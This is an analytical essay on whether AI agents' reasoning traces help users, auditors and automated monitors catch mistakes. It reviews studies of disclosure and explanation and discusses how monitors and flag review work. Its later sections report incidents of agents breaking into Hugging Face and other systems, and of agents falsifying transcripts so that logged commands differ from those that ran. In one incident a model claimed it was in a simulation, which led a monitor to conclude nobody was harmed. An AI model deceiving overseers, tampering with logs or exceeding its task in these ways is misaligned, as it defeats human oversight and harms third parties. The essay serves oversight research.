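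She would be more likely to notice the missing drain coverage if the agent showed her a short plan before it signed: buy the $1,140 policy, which doesn't cover backed-up drains, and decline the $90 add-on that would. This would work only while such messages stayed rare. If she had to approve a plan for each of thirty errands a week, she would probably start approving them as quickly as developers approve commands. Nobody has tested how many plans it would take for that to happen.

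Coding agents often depart from their plans, so the householder would also need to hear from the agent again if it changed course in a way that mattered to her. Contract lawyers have proposed a way to choose what is worth interrupting someone for. Instead of expecting buyers to read everything, *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes letting sellers enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they had put it in a standard warning box. Sellers would have to leave out terms that buyers already expect, so that the important ones weren't buried, and list the rest in order of importance. It is hard to find out what buyers expect, but this may be easier with an agent's user, since she has usually just said what she wants. The householder asked for the same cover as before, so the warning box would list the drains first.

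## Whether reading a trace improves judgement

Even if the householder reads every page of the trace, she still has to decide whether the $1,140 policy is a good buy. The trace helps only if she decides better with it than without it. The fifth of the six conditions is therefore that the reader judges correctly. A reader can misunderstand a text, or understand it and still draw the wrong conclusion.

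### Patients and borrowers who do read

A 2009 review by Falagas and colleagues collected studies of how well patients understood the information they were given when consenting to surgery. Patients' overall understanding was adequate in 6 of the 21 studies that measured it, and their understanding of the risks was adequate in 5 of 14. These patients were about to have an operation, so they had a strong reason to pay attention.

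Rewriting a consent form often doesn't improve understanding. In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to inform people who were joining medical research. Better-written forms significantly improved understanding in 6 of 15 trials, and videos and other multimedia did so in 3 of 12. Longer conversations with staff did so in 3 of 5. Understanding also improved in all 5 trials that quizzed participants and corrected their mistakes, though some participants may just have memorised the answers.

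A good form can still make a large difference to what people understand. In 2007, Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested mortgage forms on 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Participants answered questions about loans using either the existing forms or a redesigned one. With the existing forms, about half couldn't identify the loan amount and nearly nine in ten couldn't identify the total up-front charges. People using those forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for people using the new one. The participants had agreed to study the form and had no other paperwork to read, so the result doesn't show that real borrowers would choose better loans. But it is strong evidence against the view that nobody can design a disclosure that works.

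Simplification failed in a different setting, an experiment that Ben-Shahar and his colleague Adam Chilton published in 2016. People answered intimate questions after seeing one of several privacy notices, some of which followed experts' advice on simplification while others used a warning label. Neither approach noticeably improved people's understanding of how the company would use their data or made them more guarded. One possible explanation is that someone filling in a survey, unlike a borrower comparing two loans, may not be looking for any particular information.

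Readers who understand a warning can also react to it too much or too little. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, suggesting roughly $24 on average instead of $20. The students didn't discount the advice enough, and they guessed higher than students who had received no warning. In a 2004 FTC experiment, borrowers overreacted. When they learned how much a mortgage broker would earn, many rejected the broker's loan even though it was cheaper.

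An AI company could warn users that a trace may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. They would then have to decide how much to discount the trace, and nobody could tell them the right amount.

### Can readers tell which step led to which?

A trace looks like a chain of reasons, and a reader naturally assumes that each step follows from the ones that seem to support it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this assumption on traces that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote for 15 school mathematics problems.

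They deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. In symbols, sentence c influences sentence t if:

M(all sentences before t) ≠ M(all sentences before t except c)

Here M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≠ means the two versions differ in meaning. Levy and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's writing, so only the deletion could explain a change.

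Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the one that had influenced a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions.

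One question shows why the test is so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have started to plan its calculation instead of restating the facts. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres.

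This example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting the sentence about the 60 metres changes little because the model can still read the figure in the problem, so a fact that appears twice can look unimportant. The test also measures what the model writes next rather than what determines its final answer. Someone could score badly and still notice that an agent had dropped the drain cover. Scores varied by model, from 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 down to a worse-than-guessing 20.9% for Qwen3.

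The result matters more to an investigator who wants to know the agent's reasons. Even if the trace seems to make it obvious why the agent left out the drain cover, Levy and colleagues give her good reason to test that explanation, for instance by deleting the sentence about price and running the agent again.

### Recognising right answers and catching wrong ones

Most users care more about whether to accept the result than about which sentence in a trace influenced which. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a trace helps with that decision. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied the subjects but could rarely solve the problems. Each problem came with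 an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and the participants had to judge whether it was right. Four answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

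They focus on false trust, the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 47% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 45% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Trace summary | 64.6% | 48% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
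| Argument for | 75.0% | 42% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The rejection rates for wrong answers follow from the other figures. Half of the answers were right, so the share of correct judgements is the average of the acceptance rate for right answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones. For the reasoning trace, the rejection rate is 2 × 60.4 − 76.0, or about 45%.

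In one of the paper's tables, people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. In another, which gives slightly different figures, they didn't accept more wrong answers. These results don't support the abstract's claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

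Palod and colleagues also state that traces increased false trust, but their figures show that it fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with traces. They suggest that false trust was highest in the answer-only group because its members knew too little to judge an answer by itself. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the people who saw traces presumably knew no more, and the traces seem to have given them something useful.

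In this experiment, traces helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. That still weakens the case for requiring readable reasoning, which is mainly supposed to help people catch mistakes. The householder's agent made a poor choice for her, and people with a trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The experiment is also small. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 13 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The 15-point gain from traces only just exceeds this, and the paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons.

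Trace summaries had little effect. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote them, and a better one might have written more useful summaries. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a summary will have the same effect as its trace.

Participants were poor judges of the traces' value. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. They rated one-sided arguments for the answer as the most helpful explanations, even though a different model had written these after the answer was given. A company that asks users whether its explanations are helpful will therefore learn little about whether the explanations improve users' decisions.

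### Would arguments on both sides work better?

Palod and colleagues recommend giving people arguments for and against the answer. People who saw both rejected 53% of the wrong answers, the highest rate in the study. They also judged better overall than people who saw only the answer.

Compared with the trace, though, the two-sided arguments made people about 8 points less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 60.4% in both cases. The arguments may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies with a similar result, in which attempts to reduce overreliance on AI worked but didn't make people's reliance more appropriate.

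Whether more suspicion is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases, 50 of them bad, and people behave as they did in the experiment. With traces, they would approve 28 of the bad purchases and reject 228 of the 950 good ones. With arguments for and against, they would approve 23 bad purchases and reject 307 good ones. The arguments would therefore lead them to catch about 4 more bad purchases (the figures are rounded) but reject 79 more good ones. That may be worthwhile if a bad purchase leaves someone without flood cover, but not if they only get the wrong brand of soap. In practice, people would probably trust the agent more if it were nearly always right, which would change both numbers.

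The same arithmetic shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on false trust alone. In this example, false trust would be under 4% with either kind of explanation because the agent makes few mistakes. A company could report that figure even though its customers miss half of the bad purchases. The company should also have to report the share of wrong results that people catch.

Arguments for and against an answer would also help the householder, because a case against the $1,140 policy would almost have to mention the drains. But these arguments don't disclose the agent's reasoning, since in the experiment a separate model wrote them after seeing the answer. Requiring companies to show traces would therefore not produce them. Companies would have to be required to provide the arguments themselves, which would work even if the agent's own reasoning were unreadable.

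### Checklists, diagrams and plain text

If people struggle with long traces, a better layout might help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems, with the same steps presented in one of four formats: ordinary text, highlighted text that students could click through, lines of simple code, or a diagram. Students who had the diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who had ordinary text.

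These percentages need to be interpreted carefully because nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. Students' answers about which step contained the error are better evidence. They identified the right step 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with ordinary text, a difference that is hard to produce by guessing.

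Another study seems to point the other way. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six explanation formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. The most popular format, with 26% of the votes, set out a plan and then carried it out. But people located only 57% of the planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in a plain step-by-step explanation. They also reported errors in 19% of the correct explanations in the planned format, compared with 8% of the plain ones.

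Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them most. But the plain format won 22% of the vote, only two votes fewer than the winner. Each participant checked just one explanation per format for errors, so the difference in false alarms comes from about three people. The difference in finding errors is larger and more convincing.

Another difference between the studies is that Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different ways, while Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format, which changed the reasoning itself. Their results are compatible if a good display helps people follow a given explanation, but asking a model for a more elaborate explanation produces one that is harder to follow. The explanations in both studies had only a handful of steps, so neither study shows what would happen with a 30,000-word trace.

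### Twelve people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, who worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents. The traces included the agent's actions and screenshots as well as its stated reasons.

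In one task of the initial study, the agent worked out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the users noticed. Another user saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

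The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised a wrong result 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between formats, so some may have been easier. But people often said they accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed that process most clearly but hid the mistakes in individual steps.

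In the last study, the researchers linked the checklist and the assumptions to the full trace and compared this design with the original display. Each participant judged four results with each design. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to spot a wrong result with the new design and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either design, and that they made two more correct judgements with the new one only because they rejected two fewer right results. With the new design, people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong result also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people in the study, this estimate is very uncertain, and the true increase could be close to zero.

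The green ticks on the checklist may be part of the problem. The checklist ticked a requirement even if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met it, so the householder could see a tick beside "similar cover" that rested only on the agent's own claim.

This study also gives mixed evidence for showing people an agent's assumptions. Participants liked the list, and two used it to find errors in the second study, but the final design that included it didn't help them catch more errors. A list helps only if it contains the assumption that matters, and some participants worried that a short list had left things out. It may work better for the householder, who knows what she wants, than for people judging somebody else's task.

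### Missing steps and a confident tone

Some mistakes in reasoning are harder to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had AI models judge whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers then planted errors in the models' reasoning and asked 800 crowd workers whether it contained a mistake. Each worker saw one example.

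The workers reported a mistake in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that contained an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also reported a mistake in 15.5% of the explanations that had none, so the 39% overstates how often they noticed the omission. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that the models produced by themselves.

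A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to know already what should be there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. If the householder's agent never compares the two policies on drains, she could read the whole trace carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the explanation sounded, with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported mistakes in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages include the explanations without errors. The tone had almost no effect on how much people trusted the system or agreed with its verdict. The confident tone seems to have made people check less without their noticing.

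Worryingly, developers could therefore make a trace look better by training the model to sound more confident. This would not put anything false in the trace, but it could make readers less likely to find its errors. Banning confident wording would be impractical, but a regulator could require companies to test whether people catch errors in their products' explanations. The results would reflect the effect of tone along with everything else that influences readers.

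Visible flaws can be useful for the same reason. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce their reliance on wrong ones. A raw trace often contains false starts and reversals. A summary that leaves them out is easier to read but may remove signs that something went wrong.

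### When explanations do help

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 science and engineering students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT that were right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right, more than the AI's 60%.

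The explanation helped whether the AI was right or wrong. Students who saw it agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, students who saw the explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the others. With 20 students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance.

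The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students got 37% right by themselves and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation made them more confident, but they got 49% right.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, although the models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the studies. Another possibility is that the law-school questions let people check the explanation. Everything a student needs is in the question, so when the explanation claims that one statement follows from another, she can read both and check. The engineering problems in Palod and colleagues' experiment also came with written explanations, but the participants knew too little physics, chemistry and mathematics to check them.

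If that is right, the trace could help the householder judge statements she can check, such as the one about the drains, but not a statement that the insurer pays claims promptly. A company could make checking easier by linking each statement to the policy page that supports it.

### What the experiments can show about trained reviewers

The participants in these experiments were students, crowd workers and technology staff, and none had trained to review an agent's work. A professional auditor could spend a day on one case, open the documents and run the agent again. She would also learn from earlier cases, while most participants had a single session and no feedback. We therefore can't tell from their scores how well an auditor would do.

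Studies of doctors offer some evidence about expert readers, though most tested explanations other than reasoning traces. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer medical questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

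The physicians' view of the sources seemed to strongly affect whether they changed their answers. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive, so those already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without sources, so it can't show whether the sources improved accuracy. But it does show that experts can give up a right answer for a wrong one even with the evidence in front of them.

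Explanations don't reliably protect experts from bad AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the harm.

Only one of the medical studies used reasoning traces. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 315 cases from exams and textbooks. In 84% of the cases, they judged OpenAI's o3 model more trustworthy when its trace showed it using tools, such as a search of medical guidelines, than when it reasoned without them. The study measured which answers the physicians were willing to adopt, not whether they made better decisions, and they sometimes ranked a wrong answer first.

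Expertise therefore probably helps, but a regulator shouldn't assume that it solves the problem. Trained reviewers would also have to catch rarer errors than most of these experiments included. Half of the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' experiment and 40% in the law-school test, while an auditor might have to find one bad purchase among hundreds of good ones.

Before requiring traces, a regulator could test whether they help auditors, much as the FTC tested its mortgage form. It could give one group of auditors the action logs and documents from a few hundred purchases, and another group the traces as well. The test would resemble real work if only a few of the purchases were bad. The traces would be worth requiring for this purpose if the auditors who had them caught more of the bad purchases in the same time.

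## Software and specialists as the readers

A text can protect people who never read it. A patient doesn't study the trial data for her blood-pressure pills, because specialists at a drug regulator do. Supporters of readable reasoning can say the same about traces. It may not matter that customers ignore traces and judge them badly, as long as a competent auditor, investigator or monitor reads them. This is the best reply to the comparison with mandated disclosure, because most of the failures so far involve ordinary people with little time and no training.

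### When a few readers protect everyone

One version of this reply, the informed-minority hypothesis, doesn't need specialists. It goes back to a 1979 article by the law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde, who concluded that lawmakers should worry less about whether each customer is informed and more about whether enough customers shop around.

A minority of readers can in principle discipline sellers, but about a fifth of the software shoppers in Bakos and colleagues' data would have had to read the licence, and almost none opened it. The argument works better for prices, which people do compare.

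It also fails if the seller can recognise the careful customers and offer good terms only to them. An AI developer can see which users open the reasoning it shows them. It could, in principle, give those users a more careful agent, though nobody has reported a company doing this.

### People who read for a living

Annual reports have better readers than licences do. Hardly any small investor reads 50,000 words about a furniture company, but an analyst at a fund that owns a tenth of the company might. If she learns that the furniture's hinges are breaking, the fund sells its shares and the price falls, so a small investor who buys the next day pays a price that already reflects the bad news. Auditors check the accounts before publication, and journalists find some of what the auditors and analysts miss.

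The case of the energy company Enron shows that relying on specialists to read disclosures can work well or badly. In late 2000, Jim Chanos, an American investor who bets on share prices falling, read Enron's annual report. He later told Congress that he had read its notes on deals with a senior officer's own companies repeatedly and could not make sense of them. He bet against Enron and talked to Bethany McLean, a business journalist, who asked in print in March 2001 how the company made its money. Enron went bankrupt that December. But most analysts covering Enron were still recommending its shares that autumn, and its auditor, which earned large fees from the company, had approved the accounts. Chanos had no more information than they did, but he stood to gain from finding a problem.

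Nobody stands to gain much from finding a problem in the trace of a $1,140 insurance purchase, and there is no share price through which one reader's findings could reach other customers. A consumer group could still check a random sample of purchases and publish the result for every customer. If it checked 300 and found no undisclosed gaps in cover, the true rate of such gaps would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% all 300 would be clean only about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The group would struggle to get the raw traces, but for this purpose it could make test purchases and compare the policies with what the agent told the buyer.

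### Software that reads contracts

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher think language models could give consumers the kind of help analysts give investors. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), they describe programs that explain a contract in plain words, adapt the explanation to the customer, interpret particular terms and rank the contract against others. Much of consumer law assumes that people can't get this help, so Arbel and Becher expect cheap machine reading to call some of its rules into question.

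A program could also make reading worthwhile. In the earlier example, reading the trace was worth $1.50 to the householder but took $4 worth of her time, so she was right to skip it. If a program could read each trace for two cents and notice problems as often as she would, she should have it read every one. If a fifth of all customers used such programs and stopped buying from sellers who treated them badly, Schwartz and Wilde's minority might finally exist.

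However, the householder already had a program that could read contracts. Her agent interpreted the exclusion for backed-up drains correctly but didn't tell her about it. She no longer had to read the policy herself, but she depended on the agent to report its terms.

A second program could read the trace and the policy and warn her about the drains, if it had her cover requirements. Preferably, another company would make it, since the agent's developer has little reason to advertise its agent's mistakes. If everyone used the same program, sellers would learn what it checks for and adjust to it, much as listed companies changed their wording once they knew which words investors' software counted.

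### How a monitor works

Developers already use software called monitors to read traces. A monitor receives all or part of the record of an agent's run and a question, such as whether the agent is deceiving its user. It returns a verdict or a score, and the system flags the run for a reviewer if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the system flags more runs, including many more in which the agent did nothing wrong.

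Some monitors work live and can block an action, like the Anthropic classifier that stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers did. Others read the record afterwards.

Someone then has to respond to the flag. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes a new procedure for its own agents, which aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within half an hour that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop a run if nobody answers.

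Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its trace monitoring on agents that its staff used for coding, and paid less attention to research runs like the ones that went wrong. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and a monitor is more likely to catch an incident that its designers already know about.

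### What OpenAI's tests found

The most thorough public evidence on monitors comes from 13 tests, covering 24 different settings, that OpenAI published in December 2025. To mark a monitor's answers, researchers need to know what the agent really did and why, and the tests establish this in three ways:

- Researchers change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect its influence on the agent's behaviour.
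- The agent solves a problem that has only a few possible methods, such as a maths problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that it used one of them.
- The agent does something that researchers can identify from the result. If it passes the tests for an impossible programming task, for example, it must have cheated.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, scores monitors by multiplying two rates:

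Score = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of innocent cases left alone)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Guessing at random gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

The researchers gave the monitor only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything. In almost every setting, the trace alone was much more useful than the actions and answer alone, and monitors generally did best with everything. Longer traces made the agent easier to monitor. More time to think also helped the monitor more when it could see the trace. The paper describes monitorability as generally quite low when monitors had only actions or short traces.

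A developer can therefore make an agent easier to monitor by letting it reason for longer, or by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. In OpenAI's experiments, the smaller model was similarly capable and easier to monitor, but it used more computing power.

OpenAI also tried asking the agent a follow-up question after the task, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitor, particularly when the original reasoning had been short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the agent's answer without the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models weren't forthcoming in their answers and revealed more in their reasoning. If the householder asked her agent whether it had left anything out, a monitor that could read the reasoning behind the reply would learn more than she would.

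These results are a year old, and newer models are harder to monitor. The company that wrote the tests also built most of the models it tested. Monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was changing its answer to please the user, which is a subtler fault than cheating on a programming task. Monitors also miss more when an agent tries to evade them.

### Ten thousand flags for a hundred bad runs

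Even a very good monitor can overwhelm the people who review its flags. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs and 100 of them are bad. The monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. It flags 90 bad runs and 9,999 good ones, a total of 10,089. In general:

Share of flags that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of runs that are bad, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In this example, fewer than 1% of the flags are real, with about 111 false alarms for every real problem. Reviewing the flags at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A reviewer who sees that many false alarms might well start dismissing flags as quickly as developers approve permission prompts.

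The same monitor would score 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, on OpenAI's measure, which sounds excellent. OpenAI deliberately chose a measure that ignores how common bad runs are, so that researchers can compare a model that often misbehaves with one that seldom does. That makes sense, but a regulator can't tell from the score whether the reviewers can cope.

Companies can add a second screening stage where a more careful monitor reads only the flagged runs. If it keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 bad runs and about 100 good ones reach the reviewer, who can check them in a little over a week. The second stage would also miss nine more bad runs, bringing the total missed to 19.

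However, the second monitor may not be that good at clearing innocent runs. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on recordings of people doing long computer tasks, typically about 120 steps each. To create failures, they paired a recording with the instructions for a slightly different task. In one case, the instructions asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon and did everything else correctly. On the hardest 528 cases, the best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0% of the failures but also 28.2% of the successes.

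The table shows what happens if the second stage performs like that judge.

| Screening | Real flags | False flags | Share real | Bad runs missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 | 2,522 hours |
| Second stage with 1% false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 | 45 hours |
| Second stage with 28.2% false alarms | 81 | 2,820 | 2.8% | 19 | 725 hours |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for most monitoring. Lù and colleagues selected these cases because weaker models often got them wrong. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% on the easier cases, and it is no longer OpenAI's best model. But runs that have already fooled one monitor are likely to be harder than average, so the 1% in the middle row is optimistic.

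### Monitoring inside Anthropic

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document of that name, reports that roughly half of the text from agent software reaches a monitor at some point. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. Researchers can manage that number, but it doesn't show how many bad runs the filter discards. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant some bad runs and count how many reached a researcher.

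A much larger search followed several incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a very small sample for judging how much the search could miss.

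An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from runs that Anthropic thought might have had internet access, but the AI agent that gathered them had overlooked some. Anthropic didn't find the missing incident, from January, until August, when it was collecting records for outside investigators. The other incidents also went unnoticed for some time, because Anthropic had the records but hadn't looked for the problem in them. The Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had told Congress about happened in April, and that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

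A monitor can also read the right transcript and wrongly accept the model's account of events. Anthropic tested its new trace-reading monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors caught two but would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 planted harmful code on a public website. The model repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation, so the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed.

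Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident, without the preceding reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. This suggests that a second stage might do better if one of its monitors saw the actions but not the trace, because two monitors that read the same persuasive reasoning may make the same mistake. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviours reliably in the same tests.

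### Finding the decisions a customer would question

Most of these monitors look for misconduct. The householder's agent made a defensible choice that she would have wanted to hear about but a security team would not care about. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can find such choices.

One part of the test uses 100 real sessions in which a software developer objected to something a coding agent did. The monitor is given only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision the developer should have checked. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. None of the eight models tested as the monitor scored much above 0.5 out of 1. Most of them did better when the record was first sorted into groups of related requests, actions and responses. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from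 0.38 to 0.48.

The test may be a little harsh, because a monitor could flag a different decision that also deserved a look. Even so, the householder couldn't count on a monitor of this quality to mention the drains. It would probably do better if she had told it what mattered to her. Many of the developers may never have put their own priorities into words.

### Reading traces after an incident

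Traces should be especially useful to investigators, who know that something has gone wrong and can concentrate on a limited set of records. The best-documented example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning traces.

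These records helped to explain why roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Their actions alone might have suggested that they were stealing the answers to their test, but many were confident that their task was impossible and had already worked out how to produce the secret code that would count as success. The records also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining anyway.

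The traces even helped investigators spot false entries in the log, which they would normally use to check the traces. Some agents had found a way to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. In one agent's test of the trick, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its trace that the trick had worked.

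The agents worked hard to falsify their actions but showed little sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but says the agents may have learned to ignore the chance that scorers would read their traces, since OpenAI tries not to train on traces. If so, the incident supports keeping traces out of training.

OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both accounts can be true only if the monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the cases METR found.

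Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the records were incomplete. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They got the fuller set on their third visit, after pointing out the gaps. Most transcripts still lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because some of the agents' virtual computers had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had written them. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

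A bigger problem was the amount of text. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each had only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 240 words a minute would need nearly 70 working years to read all 1,300. So the investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly.

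The analysis was often poor. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an attacker used stolen credentials to submit harmful code with an innocent-looking description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose, though METR noticed no case of it lying.

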